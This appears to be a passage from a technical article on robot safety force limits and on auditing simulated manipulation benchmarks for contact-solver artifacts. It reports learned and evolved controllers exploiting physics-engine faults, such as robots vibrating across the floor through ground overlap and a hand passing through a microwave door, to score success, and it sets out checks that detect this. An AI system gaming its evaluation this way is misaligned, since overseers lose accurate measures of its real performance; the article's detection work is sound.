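Safety standards distinguish two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the standards limit both force and pressure. Pressure matters most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, while force matters most for broad contact, such as with a padded arm.

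ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016, lists limits by body region. For most regions the transient limit is twice the quasi-static one. A selection:

| Body region | Force, clamped | Force, brief push | Pressure, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | Not permitted | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² (breastbone) |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190 N/cm² (back of hand) |
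| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 250 N/cm² (thigh) |

The pressure limits come from tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so exceeding one does not imply a broken bone. The force limit alone is misleading for small tools because, on the back of the hand, the pressure limit is stricter for any contact smaller than about 0.7 cm². A screwdriver tip with an area of 0.1 cm² reaches that pressure limit at 19 N.

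A simulated hand is often a rigid shape, and its contact force then reflects the solver settings. ISO/TS 15066 offers an independent estimate that treats the body part as a mass on a spring. For a robot with effective mass $m_R$ hitting a body part of mass $m_H$ and stiffness $k$ at speed $v$,

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}$$

The specification gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre. With these values, the 0.5 kg fingertip from the earlier impact example, moving at 0.4 metres per second, would hit a free hand with a peak force of 57 N, regardless of the physics step. That is well below 280 N, but a sharp tip could still exceed the pressure limit.

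The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, has absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066 and contains its own limit values, according to IBF Solutions. ISO's catalogue still lists ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), as current after a review in 2022, although ISO marked it for revision in June 2025. An evaluation that cites "ISO limits" should therefore name the edition, and anybody assessing a real installation should take the limits from the 2025 text.

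The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the revised ISO 10218 to the list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Machinery built to a listed standard is presumed to meet the EU legal requirements it covers. The list belongs to the old Machinery Directive and lapses with it on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, gives national bodies until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards.

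Neither document covers household robots. ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from ISO 10218-2, and ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, although its principles can be useful elsewhere. A kitchen benchmark can reasonably adopt the 140 N limit, as the stove check in SPECOLA did, but this doesn't test compliance with either document.

### Policy evaluations that use force limits

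The simplest way to bring a limit into a benchmark is to count a success only if the force stayed below it:

$$S_F = \frac{\text{successful rollouts with peak force below the limit}}{\text{all rollouts}}$$

The force check on SPECOLA's stove task lowers the success rate from 98% to 68%. A limit on peak force alone is a crude check. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a force envelope that also limits impulse and how fast the force rises, with separate limits for fragile regions or phases of the task.

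*A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (Shukla, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) applies a peak force limit on real hardware. One robot arm chisels along the edge of an aluminium sheet that magnets hold to a base, while a second arm peels the sheet away. The researchers rated a finished trial excellent if the chisel force peaked below 30 N, acceptable from 30 to 40 N and unsafe at 40 N or more, and took slips and visible damage into account. Only excellent and acceptable trials counted as successes. RDP, an existing method, finished all 15 trials but succeeded in only 5. The researchers' own method, DPA-FTG, succeeded in all 15.

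They published the peak force of every trial, so anyone can see how much the result depends on the limit:

| Peak force must stay below | DPA-FTG | RDP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 N | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 40 N | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| 50 N | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| 60 N | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

DPA-FTG is gentler whatever the limit, but RDP's success rate can be anything from 0 to 100% depending on the limit chosen. The study does not derive its bands from the strength of the sheet or the chisel, so there is no physical reason to prefer 40 N to 50 N. Publishing the individual force peaks solves much of this problem, because readers can apply the limit for their own parts.

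In a purely simulated test, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-ACT*, started from ACT, a policy trained on demonstrations, and trained it further with a reward that penalized excessive force. The task, in MuJoCo, was to trace the inside of a rubber ring on a metal part with a thin probe, and the force limit was 60 N. They ran each policy in the same 50 seeded episodes of 300 control steps:

| Policy | Median peak force | Highest force | Readings above 60 N | Episodes with a reading above 60 N |
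|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 105.4 N | 8,452.5 N | 4.6% | 20% |
| Diffusion Policy | 6.76 N | 3,144.6 N | 2.0% | 56% |
| π0.5 | 8.35 N | 7,349.0 N | 5.1% | 88% |
| PAC-ACT | 20.74 N | 120.9 N | 0.1% | 6% |

The further training evidently removed the extreme forces, but the medians are harder to trust. If 88% of π0.5's episodes contain a reading above the 60 N limit, the median of its episode peaks must also be above 60 N, yet the published value is 8.35 N. Diffusion Policy's figures have the same problem. ACT's median is above the limit, although only a fifth of its episodes exceeded it. The medians and the percentages therefore cannot describe the same peaks, and the headline drop from 105.4 to 20.74 N is based on the medians. The researchers also took only one reading per action, and the policies acted only 10 times a second, so the data for all four policies omit brief spikes between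 readings.

A separate test in *PAC-ACT* gave success rates of 60% for ACT and 100% for PAC-ACT. When a paper reports success and force breaches separately, readers can bound the share of episodes that succeeded without exceeding the force limit. If the two tests are comparable, between 40% and 60% of ACT's episodes succeeded and stayed below 60 N, compared with 94% of PAC-ACT's.

Pang and colleagues also repeated the training with a probe 2.5 mm in radius instead of 1.5 mm. They excluded that run from their conclusions about force, partly because the same force produces a different pressure with a thicker probe. If the probes have flat ends, the thicker one has 2.8 times the area, so 167 N on it produces the same pressure as 60 N on the thin one.

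A force limit can also be part of the policy's input. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained assembly policies in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator with a penalty proportional to the force above a threshold, and varied the threshold so that users could choose it later. They then compared several versions of their method with two others in 855 trials on a real Franka arm. In the peg task, the peak force averaged 12.84 N for FORGE and 21.15 N for policies trained with the older IndustReal method, with success rates of 84% and 82%. For an M16 nut, which slips in the gripper more easily, FORGE policies again applied less force and also succeeded more often, at 69% against 36%.

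When comparing these results with a force limit, it matters whether the limit applies to mean or peak force. In a further test, Noseworthy and colleagues compared the mean force in each trial with a threshold of 7.5 N. In the main peg trials, the mean was 5.51 N, less than half the average peak. A policy's mean force can stay below a threshold even when its force exceeds that threshold at every impact.

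A force limit can also be too low. In one experiment, a snap-fit buckle needed 15 N to close. The robot started with a force threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt it classified as a failure. The buckle closed in all 10 runs, 9 times on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 N. A benchmark with a fixed limit of 10 N would reject every correct insertion of this buckle.

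*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot to pick small objects from a person's palm. The PyBullet simulation modeled the hand as a 0.5 kg flat plate and set a force limit of 50 N. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded the limit in 52% of rollouts. Adding a reward for gentle contact cut this to 13%, and further terms for smooth motion and a slower approach cut it to 0.2%. The paper also describes the last result as a single violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%.

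The researchers then tested the policy in 360 handovers with 12 people and a real UR3e arm. The force stayed below 10 N every time, and below 7 N in 95% of trials. Universal Robots rates the arm's wrist sensor as accurate to 3.5 N, so many of the smaller readings are within its error, but even the largest is far below 50 N.

The handovers do not validate the simulated forces, because the real robot had an additional safety filter that capped the kinetic energy of its hand at 0.30 joules. Mulkana and colleagues argue that this cap guarantees a force below 50 N. The cap limits the 0.93 kg hand to about 0.8 metres per second, and therefore its momentum to 0.75 newton-seconds, but the force also depends on how long the impact lasts. At that speed, the average force would exceed 50 N if the hand stopped in less than 15 milliseconds. A soft palm may well give the hand enough time to stop, but a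 knuckle pressed against a table might not.

### What a breach of a limit proves

When a simulated force exceeds a valid limit, either the motion is unsafe or the force is wrong. An estimate that does not depend on the contact solver can often show which. If the mass-and-spring formula also gives a force above the limit at the logged speed, the motion is unsafe whatever the solver computed. If only the logged force exceeds the limit, the auditor should suspect the contact settings first.

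A rollout can be a real failure even if its reported force is unrealistic. Pang and colleagues attribute ACT's 8,452.5 N to the policy driving its probe into the rigid table from an unfamiliar position. A real arm would have hit the table too, so the rollout should count as a failure, but the force value is doubtful. If the force lasted one physics step of 2 milliseconds, its impulse would be 17 newton-seconds, enough to stop a 5 kg mass moving at 3.4 metres per second, which is far faster than any careful tracing task requires. The reported force is also twice the overload limit of the ATI sensor in its strongest direction.

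A breach is not evidence of an exploit. ACT's collision with the table, for example, did not help it trace the ring.

Simulated forces within the limits do not show that a policy is safe either. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, that safety covers more than force thresholds. Soft contact also keeps simulated peaks low, as in the earlier fingertip impact, which reached only 20 N at MuJoCo's default settings. For a steel tip striking aluminium, Hertz's theory gives a peak near 2,200 N, assuming the metal stays elastic and nothing behind the tip gives way. Real metal yields and arms flex, so the true peak would be lower, but the simulated 20 N is not evidence that the impact would be gentle.

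Overlap can require little force. At the same default settings, a force of only about 4 N holds a peg with an effective mass of 0.1 kg steadily 0.9 mm inside the wall of its socket. A real peg could not be there, but the force is below every limit given above, including the one for a human face.

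## What force drawn from overlap looks like in the records

Force limits can miss a policy that depends on overlap, so an auditor also has to look at how depth, force and motion change together from one physics step to the next. Six patterns are worth searching for, though each also has innocent causes. The examples with round numbers are invented to show a mechanism, while the cases with a named source happened in actual runs.

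### Why a momentum check finds nothing

Checking that momentum is conserved usually doesn't reveal faulty contact, because the solver applies equal and opposite impulses to the two bodies. These add up to zero whether or not the bodies really touched. The 10-gram can that PhysX threw out in RoboTwin left with 0.22 newton-seconds of momentum. Its 0.5 kg basket received the same amount in the opposite direction, enough to move a free basket at 0.44 metres per second.

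Checking one body at a time doesn't help much either. The simulator computed the can's motion from the logged impulses, so its change of momentum matches them even if a force is unphysical. A mismatch would only reveal a gap in the log, such as a missing contact. Kinetic energy does not cancel the way momentum does, and Zhou and colleagues found that the can gained 2.4 joules while no part of the robot touched it.

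### Violent release

A solver that removes an overlap very quickly turns depth into speed. To clear a depth $d$ within one physics step $\Delta t$, the bodies must separate at $d/\Delta t$. For 10 mm and a 2 ms step, that is 5 metres per second, and the body normally keeps this speed once it is free. A cap $v_\text{max}$ on the correction speed changes the result to

$$v = \min\left(\frac{d}{\Delta t},\; v_\text{max}\right)$$

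For a 200-gram block with 10 mm of overlap against a fixed surface, this gives:

| Cap on correction speed | Steps to clear the overlap | Exit speed | Force in the first step | Height if thrown straight up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 m/s | 500 N | 1.3 m |
| 3 m/s | 2 | 3 m/s | 300 N | 46 cm |
| 1 m/s | 5 | 1 m/s | 100 N | 5 cm |
| 0.1 m/s | 50 | 0.1 m/s | 10 N | 0.5 mm |

Nearly all the force is applied in the first step, because after that the block is already moving at the required speed. The log therefore shows one tall force spike, a depth that decreases linearly to zero, and a speed that persists after the overlap is gone. If many releases in a benchmark end at about the same speed, and that speed matches the solver's cap, the cap probably determined it.

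Real engines only roughly follow this arithmetic. Across 99 ejections on the can task, PhysX recorded a median overlap of 21.5 mm, which implies a velocity change of 5.4 m/s over its 4 ms step, but the can's recorded change was 4.36 m/s. Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in the basket at 300 poses, nearly all of them overlapping, with no robot in the scene. They counted a can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm.

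| Engine and setting | Exit speed | Cans thrown |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin settings | 8.77 m/s | 91% |
| PhysX, cap of 1 m/s | 1.36 m/s | 65% |
| PhysX, cap of 0.1 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0% |
| MuJoCo, default time constant (20 ms) | 0.56 m/s | 5% |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 1.99 m/s | 42% |

The cap works, although the can left about a third faster than it allows. Release speed also depends on depth less regularly than the formula suggests. When the can started inside the basket's floor instead, PhysX pushed it out at only 0.04 metres per second from depths up to 10 mm, but at 4.2 metres per second from 20 mm. In Bullet, the speed from 20 mm rose from 1.02 to 10.22 metres per second when the researchers raised one error-correction setting to 0.8. The quotient $d/\Delta t$ is thus a guide to how fast a release could be, but not every deep overlap will produce that speed.

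Some engines remove the velocity they add to separate overlapping objects. The open-source engine Rapier caps this velocity at 3 metres per second by default, then solves the contacts again without the correction so that the added motion does not stay in the simulation, according to its *Integration parameters* page. An object could then jump several millimetres out of a wall with a recorded velocity near zero. Comparing its change of position with its velocity over the same step should reveal the jump.

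In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) describes training a robot arm in MuJoCo to pick up a cube. Some runs crashed with invalid numbers, and recordings of the last 100 steps showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed. Frizza had earlier made the contacts very stiff to stop the gripper from sinking into objects. Simplifying the gripper's shape to a box let Frizza return to the default softness, and the crashes became rare. Frizza gives no sign that the policy gained reward from the ejection.

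Gravity is the most common cause of false alarms, since a bottle dropped into a bin also moves fast just after a contact. Zhou and colleagues divide the object's peak speed by $\sqrt{2gh}$, the speed of free fall from the height it has dropped, and keep the event only if the ratio exceeds 1.5. On one bin task, this rule removed all 20 false alarms. Another rule covers objects that ride on something else, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoves across the floor. It discards the event unless the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever carried it. Neither rule would remove an event in which a block squirts out of a hard, crooked pinch, though a real block can do this too.

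### Separation faster than approach

A ball dropped on a floor doesn't bounce higher than it started. Two bodies that collide with no other force on them should likewise separate no faster than they approached, measured at the contact point along the contact normal. A motor that keeps pushing complicates the comparison, so the limit needs an allowance:

$$v_\text{out} \le v_\text{in} + \frac{1}{m}\int |F_m|\,dt$$

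Here $m$ is the effective mass along the normal, and $F_m$ is the sum of all forces along the normal except the contact force, mainly from motors and gravity. The integral runs from first touch to separation. The limit holds for any contact that returns no more energy than the motion and the motor put in.

Suppose a fingertip with an effective mass of 0.5 kg makes contact at 0.4 m/s and leaves 10 ms later at 0.9 m/s, while the motor pulls it back with 10 N. The motor can add at most 10 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.2 m/s, so the finger should leave at no more than 0.6 m/s, and the contact supplied the other 0.3 m/s.

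A long physics step is not enough to cause such an excess. At 0.4 metres per second, the finger can end a 2 ms step 0.8 mm inside the surface. If the solver removes all of that overlap in the next step, the finger leaves at 0.4 metres per second, the speed at which it arrived. This looks like a perfectly elastic bounce, which is suspicious for a steel tip on wood, but it stays within the limit. Overlap that pushes the finger past the limit must have another source. The finger may have slid in sideways, a reset may have placed it there, or collision detection may have reported a depth that did not exist.

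The clearest candidate among learned or evolved controllers dates from the 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and selected them for jumping. Some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a particular way, which triggered an error in the collision code and sent them into the air. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case in a collection of accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures.

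The account does not mention overlap. Equal and opposite forces between two parts of one body cannot lift the whole body on their own, so either the creature also pushed against the ground or the error made the forces no longer equal and opposite. A momentum check would have caught the second case.

Real mechanisms with stored tension can also exceed the limit. A spring-loaded latch can push a finger away faster than the finger arrived because the spring was already compressed when the rollout began. Measuring speed at an object's centre can also cause false alarms, since a spinning object can turn rotation into forward motion when it touches something.

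### Trapping without a grasp

An object can hang from a robot hand without a grip that friction could sustain, because the fingers are inside the object and the two shapes have interlocked. In the log, the overlap persists and the object follows the hand, but the contact forces may be quite small.

A force balance on the held object helps to identify this. With $f_i$ for the contact forces on the object, $g$ for gravity and $a$ for its acceleration, the motion obeys

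$$m a = m g + \sum_i f_i$$

If the object hangs still, the contact forces on it add up to an upward force equal to its weight. This is also true of a trapped object in the simulator, so the auditor again learns nothing from the sum and has to check which contacts carry the weight and whether the real surfaces could carry it the same way.

Suppose two fingers hold a 200-gram block by its vertical sides. The fingers press horizontally, so friction must carry the block's whole weight of 2 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the normal forces have to total at least 4 N, or 2 N per finger. If the log shows only 1 N in total from horizontal presses, friction carries at most 0.5 N. Some other contact must carry at least 1.5 N, and its normal must point at least partly upwards. On a real block, that takes a finger or a table under the bottom face. If neither is there, the simulated block is resting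 on a finger that has penetrated it.

For faces like these, a single ratio summarizes the test:

$$R = \frac{|m(a-g)|}{\mu \sum_i f_{n,i}}$$

The numerator is the load that the grip must carry, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $f_{n,i}$ are the normal forces on the vertical faces. If the ratio is above 1, friction cannot hold the object. In the example, the ratio is 2 / (0.5 × 1) = 4. The load has to account for acceleration, because lifting the same block at 5 m/s² raises it from 2 N to about 3 N.

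Curved objects need a fuller check. For each contact, the auditor finds the nearest point on the design mesh, takes the surface normal there, and tests whether any set of forces within the friction limits could balance both the object's weight and the torque it produces. If no set can, the simulated hold depends on something the real parts lack.

An unsound grasp can still pass the test. Two fingers buried 5 mm deep in a block can press on it hard enough for friction to hold it easily, and then only the penetration depth shows that anything is wrong.

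The best-documented case of trapping comes from reference grasps rather than a learned policy. In *D-Grasp*, Christen, Kocabas and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to pick up objects with a simulated human hand, guided by one recorded or generated hand pose per grasp. To test whether the reference poses worked alone, they placed the object in the hand, held the pose with simple joint controllers, and counted a success if the object had not slipped and fallen after 5 seconds with no table beneath it. In another comparison, they first ran an optimization that moved the relevant parts of the fingers towards the nearest points on the object's surface.

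The results for test grasps taken from recordings of people were:

| | Reference pose | Adjusted pose | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 objects, success | 35% | 50% | 63% |
| All 20 objects, overlap | 4.4 cm³ | 9.7 cm³ | 1.8 cm³ |
| Bowl, success | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Bowl, overlap | 5.8 cm³ | 13.4 cm³ | 1.6 cm³ |
| Bleach bottle, success | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Bleach bottle, overlap | 10.4 cm³ | 15.4 cm³ | 2.1 cm³ |

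The adjustment more than doubled the average overlap and raised the success rate. For the bowl and the bleach bottle, the adjusted poses beat the learned policy. Christen and colleagues explain that deeply overlapping objects can get caught in the hand mesh and so cannot fall, and they advise reading a success rate only together with other measures. Their policy did not learn to hold objects this way. It had the highest overall success with the least overlap, and its reward stopped increasing with contact force beyond a limit proportional to the object's weight.

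It is less certain how much of the higher success comes from entanglement. The bleach bottle's three success rates are all multiples of 20%, so they could be based on as few as five grasps. On the larger training set, the adjustment nearly doubled the bottle's overlap, from 8.3 to 15.6 cm³, but its success rate stayed at 61%. A pitcher's overlap in the test set rose from 7.8 to 25.5 cm³, also with no change in success. The adjustment also brought fingers into contact with the object, which could improve a grip that doesn't depend on entanglement. A force balance on the bowl might have resolved the question, but the researchers published no contact forces.

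The overlap volumes do not show how deeply the solver's own shapes overlapped while the object hung in the grasp because, as Abuelsamen points out, they describe detailed meshes that the simulator never used. They measure how much of the hand lay inside the object at a single moment at the end of the grasp. With the simulation's own simplified shapes, the learned policy showed no penetration. The volumes are still a fair measure of how realistic the grasp looks.

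RoboLab, a benchmark on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, shows similar behavior when policies control the robot. Zhou and colleagues flagged an episode if, half a second after the gripper opened, the object touched only the fingers and then moved at least 10 cm with them within 2 seconds. They flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In 10 of 20 clips they checked by eye, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. A plate rose 10 cm with a single finger, and a drill hung from a single finger beyond the edge of the table. Friction cannot explain either case, because nothing held the object against the finger from the other side. The researchers have not traced the cause, so overlap is only a possible explanation.

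Hooks and ledges produce the same record without drawing force from overlap. A mug hanging by its handle, or a bowl resting on open fingers, needs no friction to hold it up, but its contact normals also point upwards on the design mesh.

### Normal reversal in a thin wall

Engines often push a body out of a wall by the shortest route. When a small tip passes the middle of the wall, the shortest way out is the far side, and the force that was resisting the tip starts to help it through. For a tip moving at 0.2 metres per second into a 2 mm wall, with 2 ms steps and no effect from the force yet, the log would read:

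| Step | Distance past the near face | Reported depth | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 mm | 0.4 mm | Back |
| 2 | 0.8 mm | 0.8 mm | Back |
| 3 | 1.2 mm | 0.8 mm | Forward |
| 4 | 1.6 mm | 0.4 mm | Forward |
| 5 | 2.0 mm | 0 | None |

The depth rises and falls as if the tip had touched the wall and withdrawn, although the tip kept moving forward. If the solver removed the 0.8 mm within one step after the reversal, the tip would leave the far side at 0.4 metres per second, twice its original speed. To find such events, an auditor can search for pairs of shapes whose contact normal reverses between two steps while they still overlap.

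The reversal comes later if the engine uses the whole shape of the moving body. When a body of length $L$ has moved a distance $x$ past the near face of a wall of thickness $w$, it must move $x$ to back out or $w - x + L$ to exit forward. The forward path becomes shorter only when $x$ exceeds $(w+L)/2$, which is when the body's centre passes the centre of the wall. A 10 mm cube has to get 6 mm past the near face of a 2 mm wall before the push reverses. Slender tips and contact methods that test individual points are therefore the most vulnerable to early reversal.

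A contact normal can also reverse without any crossing. Zhou and colleagues examined the contacts between can and basket in 35 ejection episodes on the can task. One step before ejection, the normal pointed the right way in all 1,958 contacts. At ejection, it pointed the wrong way in 34 of the 35 episodes. PhysX had selected the wrong face of a convex piece and reported the depth as the gap between the pieces plus that piece's thickness.

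The documented cases involving learned controllers show only the outcome. For example, a reversed contact normal may have helped the hide-and-seek agents push a ramp through a wall, but nobody published the contact normals.

The contact normal reverses legitimately when a loose peg rattles between two opposite walls. The penetration depth returns to zero between the two contacts, and if the socket is built from several pieces, the pair of shapes in contact also changes. A fingertip rolling over an edge also turns the normal sharply, though rarely by more than 90 degrees. Some engines swap the order in which they list the two shapes, which flips the sign of the normal without changing the force.

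### Deep overlap while the task advances

A peg that moves down through a socket wall needs no spike, rebound or reversal. The wall pushes back too weakly to stop it, and the peg slides along inside. What distinguishes this pattern is the timing: the task makes progress during the overlap. An auditor can measure this as the share of the movement that happens while the depth is greater than real parts would allow:

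$$P = \frac{\text{progress made while the depth exceeds the limit}}{\text{total progress}}$$

Suppose a peg with 0.5 mm of clearance descends 30 mm and overlaps the wall on one side by 0.9 mm for the last 27 mm, so $P$ is 90%. At that overlap, the wall pushes on the peg with 4 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.25, this produces only 1 N of resistance to the descent. A real peg this far off centre would have stopped at the rim, but in the log, overlap depth and contact force are flat, unremarkable lines.

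*DORA* (2025) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning to make a robot hand use objects by their functional parts, such as handles. With a microwave, the policy tended to pass the hand through the door instead of gripping it in the intended place and moving it steadily. The paper attributes this directly to the policy exploiting unrealistic penetration, but gives no figures for depth or force.

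The evidence from the peg policies that Chen and colleagues trained in Bullet is more mixed. The peg visibly overlapped the container in many successful trials, which evidently contaminated those successes, but overlap did not seem to be a shortcut that made the task easier to learn. After about 20 training iterations, the Bullet policy succeeded about 75% of the time, while the policy trained in the intersection-free simulator succeeded more than 90%.

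A scoring rule can count an episode with this fault as a success even if the policy did not learn to exploit it. Abuelsamen describes a simulated handover in which a hand controlled by a learned policy takes an object from a stationary hand. The often-quoted 94% success rate, from 100 episodes with a short prism, includes episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve the collisions and the object passed through the giver's hand. Tang and colleagues guard against this in peg insertion by making a second count of successes that includes only episodes with little overlap.

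Soft parts are the main benign cause of overlap. A rubber seal or a snap-fit clip has to deform before it goes in, and a simulator with rigid shapes can represent that only as overlap. Replayed motion can also cause benign overlap. Abuelsamen notes that when DeXtreme, a system for turning a cube in a robot hand, replayed real motion in simulation, the shapes overlapped because the camera-based pose estimates were slightly wrong. People have often misread that result as a failure of the contact model.

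### Small pulses that carry an object along

Repeated corrections can move a body even when each one is small. A 200-gram object that lands on the floor at 0.25 metres per second can sink in by 0.5 mm in one 2 ms step. If the solver removes that depth in the next step, the object leaves at 0.25 metres per second, rises about 3 mm and lands again 51 ms later. If it sinks in by the full 0.5 mm at every landing, it never stops hopping. With a sideways speed of 0.05 metres per second, it moves 2.5 mm per hop, or 5 cm every second.

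The depth trace shows short, evenly spaced spikes. Each landing takes an impulse of 0.1 newton-seconds, or 50 N over one simulation step, and the force is zero between landings. Averaged over a 50 ms policy action, the force is 2 N, which equals the object's weight. A log that stores only averages would look the same as one for an object at rest on the floor.

Lehman and colleagues describe simulated robots that evolved to move by using the force produced when they overlapped with the ground. Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that used short time steps for bodies with many cells and longer ones for bodies with few, on the assumption that small bodies were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a handful of cells, which lengthened the time step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them back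 out, and the robots vibrated swiftly across the floor.

This is the most complete account of a controller that benefits from overlap, because it describes the overlap, the corrective force and why selection favoured both. It also concerns locomotion, for which other evidence is scarce. The researchers added damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

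A second story in the collection may also involve force drawn from overlap. In the video game NERO, robots that evolved during play learned to wiggle up vertical walls because of a bug in the game's engine. The account does not explain the bug, so the resemblance to Cheney's robots may be superficial.

Policies can cause pulses without any fault in the contact. Frizza's arm jittered in all its joints, and a jittering gripper taps an object many times a second. Repeated contact can also be intentional, as when factories move small parts along vibrating tracks. The spacing of the pulses can help identify their source, because taps from the policy should follow the interval between its actions, whereas the hops in the example depend on the physics step and gravity.

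### How much the documented cases establish

In four of the cases above, somebody observed an optimized controller benefiting from faulty contact. They differ in how firmly they connect the benefit to overlap:

| Case | Source | Method | Link to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots drifting over the ground | Lehman and colleagues | Evolution | Stated, with the corrective force |
| Hand passing through a microwave door | *DORA* | Reinforcement learning | Stated, without measurements |
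| Creatures launched by touching their own parts | Lehman and colleagues | Evolution | Collision error, overlap not mentioned |
| Robots walking up walls | Lehman and colleagues | Evolution | Engine bug of unknown kind |

The ramp in hide-and-seek would be a fifth case, also without a contact record. The pegs in Bullet are a weaker case, because inaccurate motion could have produced the same positions. The ejected cans, Frizza's block, the entangled reference grasps and the objects stuck to open grippers are also real events, but none of them shows that a policy learned to exploit the fault.

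None of these accounts of optimized controllers includes depth and force at each physics step. The detailed traces come almost entirely from the cans, where the fault usually hurt the policy. The expected traces for the other patterns follow from contact mechanics, and nobody has yet checked them against a confirmed exploit.

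## Telling an exploit from ordinary solver error

With no trace from a confirmed exploit to compare against, an auditor has to rule out the ordinary explanations. The easier checks need only the log, and the others need new simulations. Only a rerun with corrected contact can show directly that a success depended on overlap.

### Dividing depth by what the load explains

Because normal depth grows with load and approach speed, the auditor divides the observed depth by the depth expected under the same conditions:

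$$\rho = \frac{d_\text{obs}}{d_\text{load} + d_\text{speed} + d_0}$$

$d_\text{load}$ is the resting depth under the load, taken from the formula in MuJoCo's modelling guide or, for other engines, from a test that presses the same two shapes together with known weights. $d_\text{speed}$ is the most depth an impact can add. For a hard contact, it is roughly the approach speed times the step length. At MuJoCo's default damping, it is the approach speed times the time constant, divided by 2.718. The small floor $d_0$, here 0.05 mm, keeps the ratio finite when nothing is pressing.

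The load has to be calculated from the object's weight and the motor forces, not the logged contact force. In a soft contact, the engine computes the contact force from the depth, so a false overlap of 20 mm produces a force that matches it, and the ratio between depth and load would look normal.

With MuJoCo's default settings, four contacts from the earlier examples give:

| Contact | Depth | Expected depth plus floor | Ratio |
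|---|---|---|---|
| Light fingertip pressing with 10 N | 2.0 mm | 2.05 mm | 1.0 |
| Fingertip arriving at 0.1 m/s, no other load | 0.7 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.9 |
| Peg pushed into a socket wall with about 4 N | 0.9 mm | 0.95 mm | 0.9 |
| Peg at rest in the wall, nothing pushing | 0.9 mm | 0.05 mm | 18 |

The last row needs an explanation, such as a bad starting position or a false contact. In the third row, the peg is where a real peg could not be, but the ratio is normal because the softness settings fully account for the depth. The ratio finds only overlap that the engine's contact model cannot account for. To find overlap that real parts could not have, the auditor also has to compare the depth with the clearance and with the real material's indentation.

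Sometimes a contact is deeper than any load could explain. In one LIBERO episode, Zhou and colleagues found a contact 242.8 mm deep between a mug and a plate of the microwave, with a force of 412 N, while MuJoCo's own distance query gave 1.4 mm.

A related check, which needs no contact formula, compares the depth at first contact with the distance the bodies travelled in the step before, because a real overlap cannot grow faster than the bodies move. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 832 events in RoboLab. In 609 the contact was shallower than 3 mm, and in 163 the depth was consistent with the distance travelled. In the other 60 it exceeded that distance by more than 2 mm. In one of these, a dressing bottle and a finger reached 30 mm of overlap in a single step while the bottle moved 0.1 mm.

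### Baselines that match the contact

Penetration depth in harmless contacts varies around the expected value, and baseline rollouts show by how much. The simplest baselines are scenes without a moving robot, where deep overlap cannot come from a policy. The auditor lets each object rest on the table, drops it from a few centimetres, and builds any stacks the task involves.

Whether a test reveals solver error depends on the scenes chosen. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes in MuJoCo, PhysX and Rigid IPC, a simulator that prevents intersections. The only failure was in PhysX, when a heavy cube landed on a light one. Their overlap reached 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 metres per second. Without that scene, PhysX would have shown no failures, even though a heavy gripper holding a light object is common in manipulation.

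Passive scenes also lack squeezing and insertion, so we can learn little from the heap of falling objects that Borse and colleagues used to compare engines about how a solver handles a peg that an arm presses sideways. The second baseline is therefore a scripted controller on the same task, with the same robot, objects and solver settings. For a peg, the script can read the exact position of the hole, move above it and descend slowly.

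The auditor should compare penetration depths only between contacts of the same kind, grouped by body pair, type (face, edge or corner), load, and number of simultaneous contacts. If the script touches the socket at 0.05 metres per second and the policy at 0.2, the policy's impacts will be about four times as deep, which may mean the contact is violent but isn't evidence of an exploit.

A scripted baseline can contain the same contact artifacts as the policy being audited. On RoboTwin's can task, the scripted demonstration produced an artifact on 18 of 60 starting scenes. An auditor who set a limit near the top of that baseline's depths would accept 2 cm of overlap as normal and pass every ejected can. The auditor should therefore inspect each of the deepest baseline contacts before using them to set a limit. With the repaired collision threshold in PhysX, only 1 of the 60 scenes still had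 an artifact, so the repaired engine would give a far better baseline.

### Checking that the solver converged

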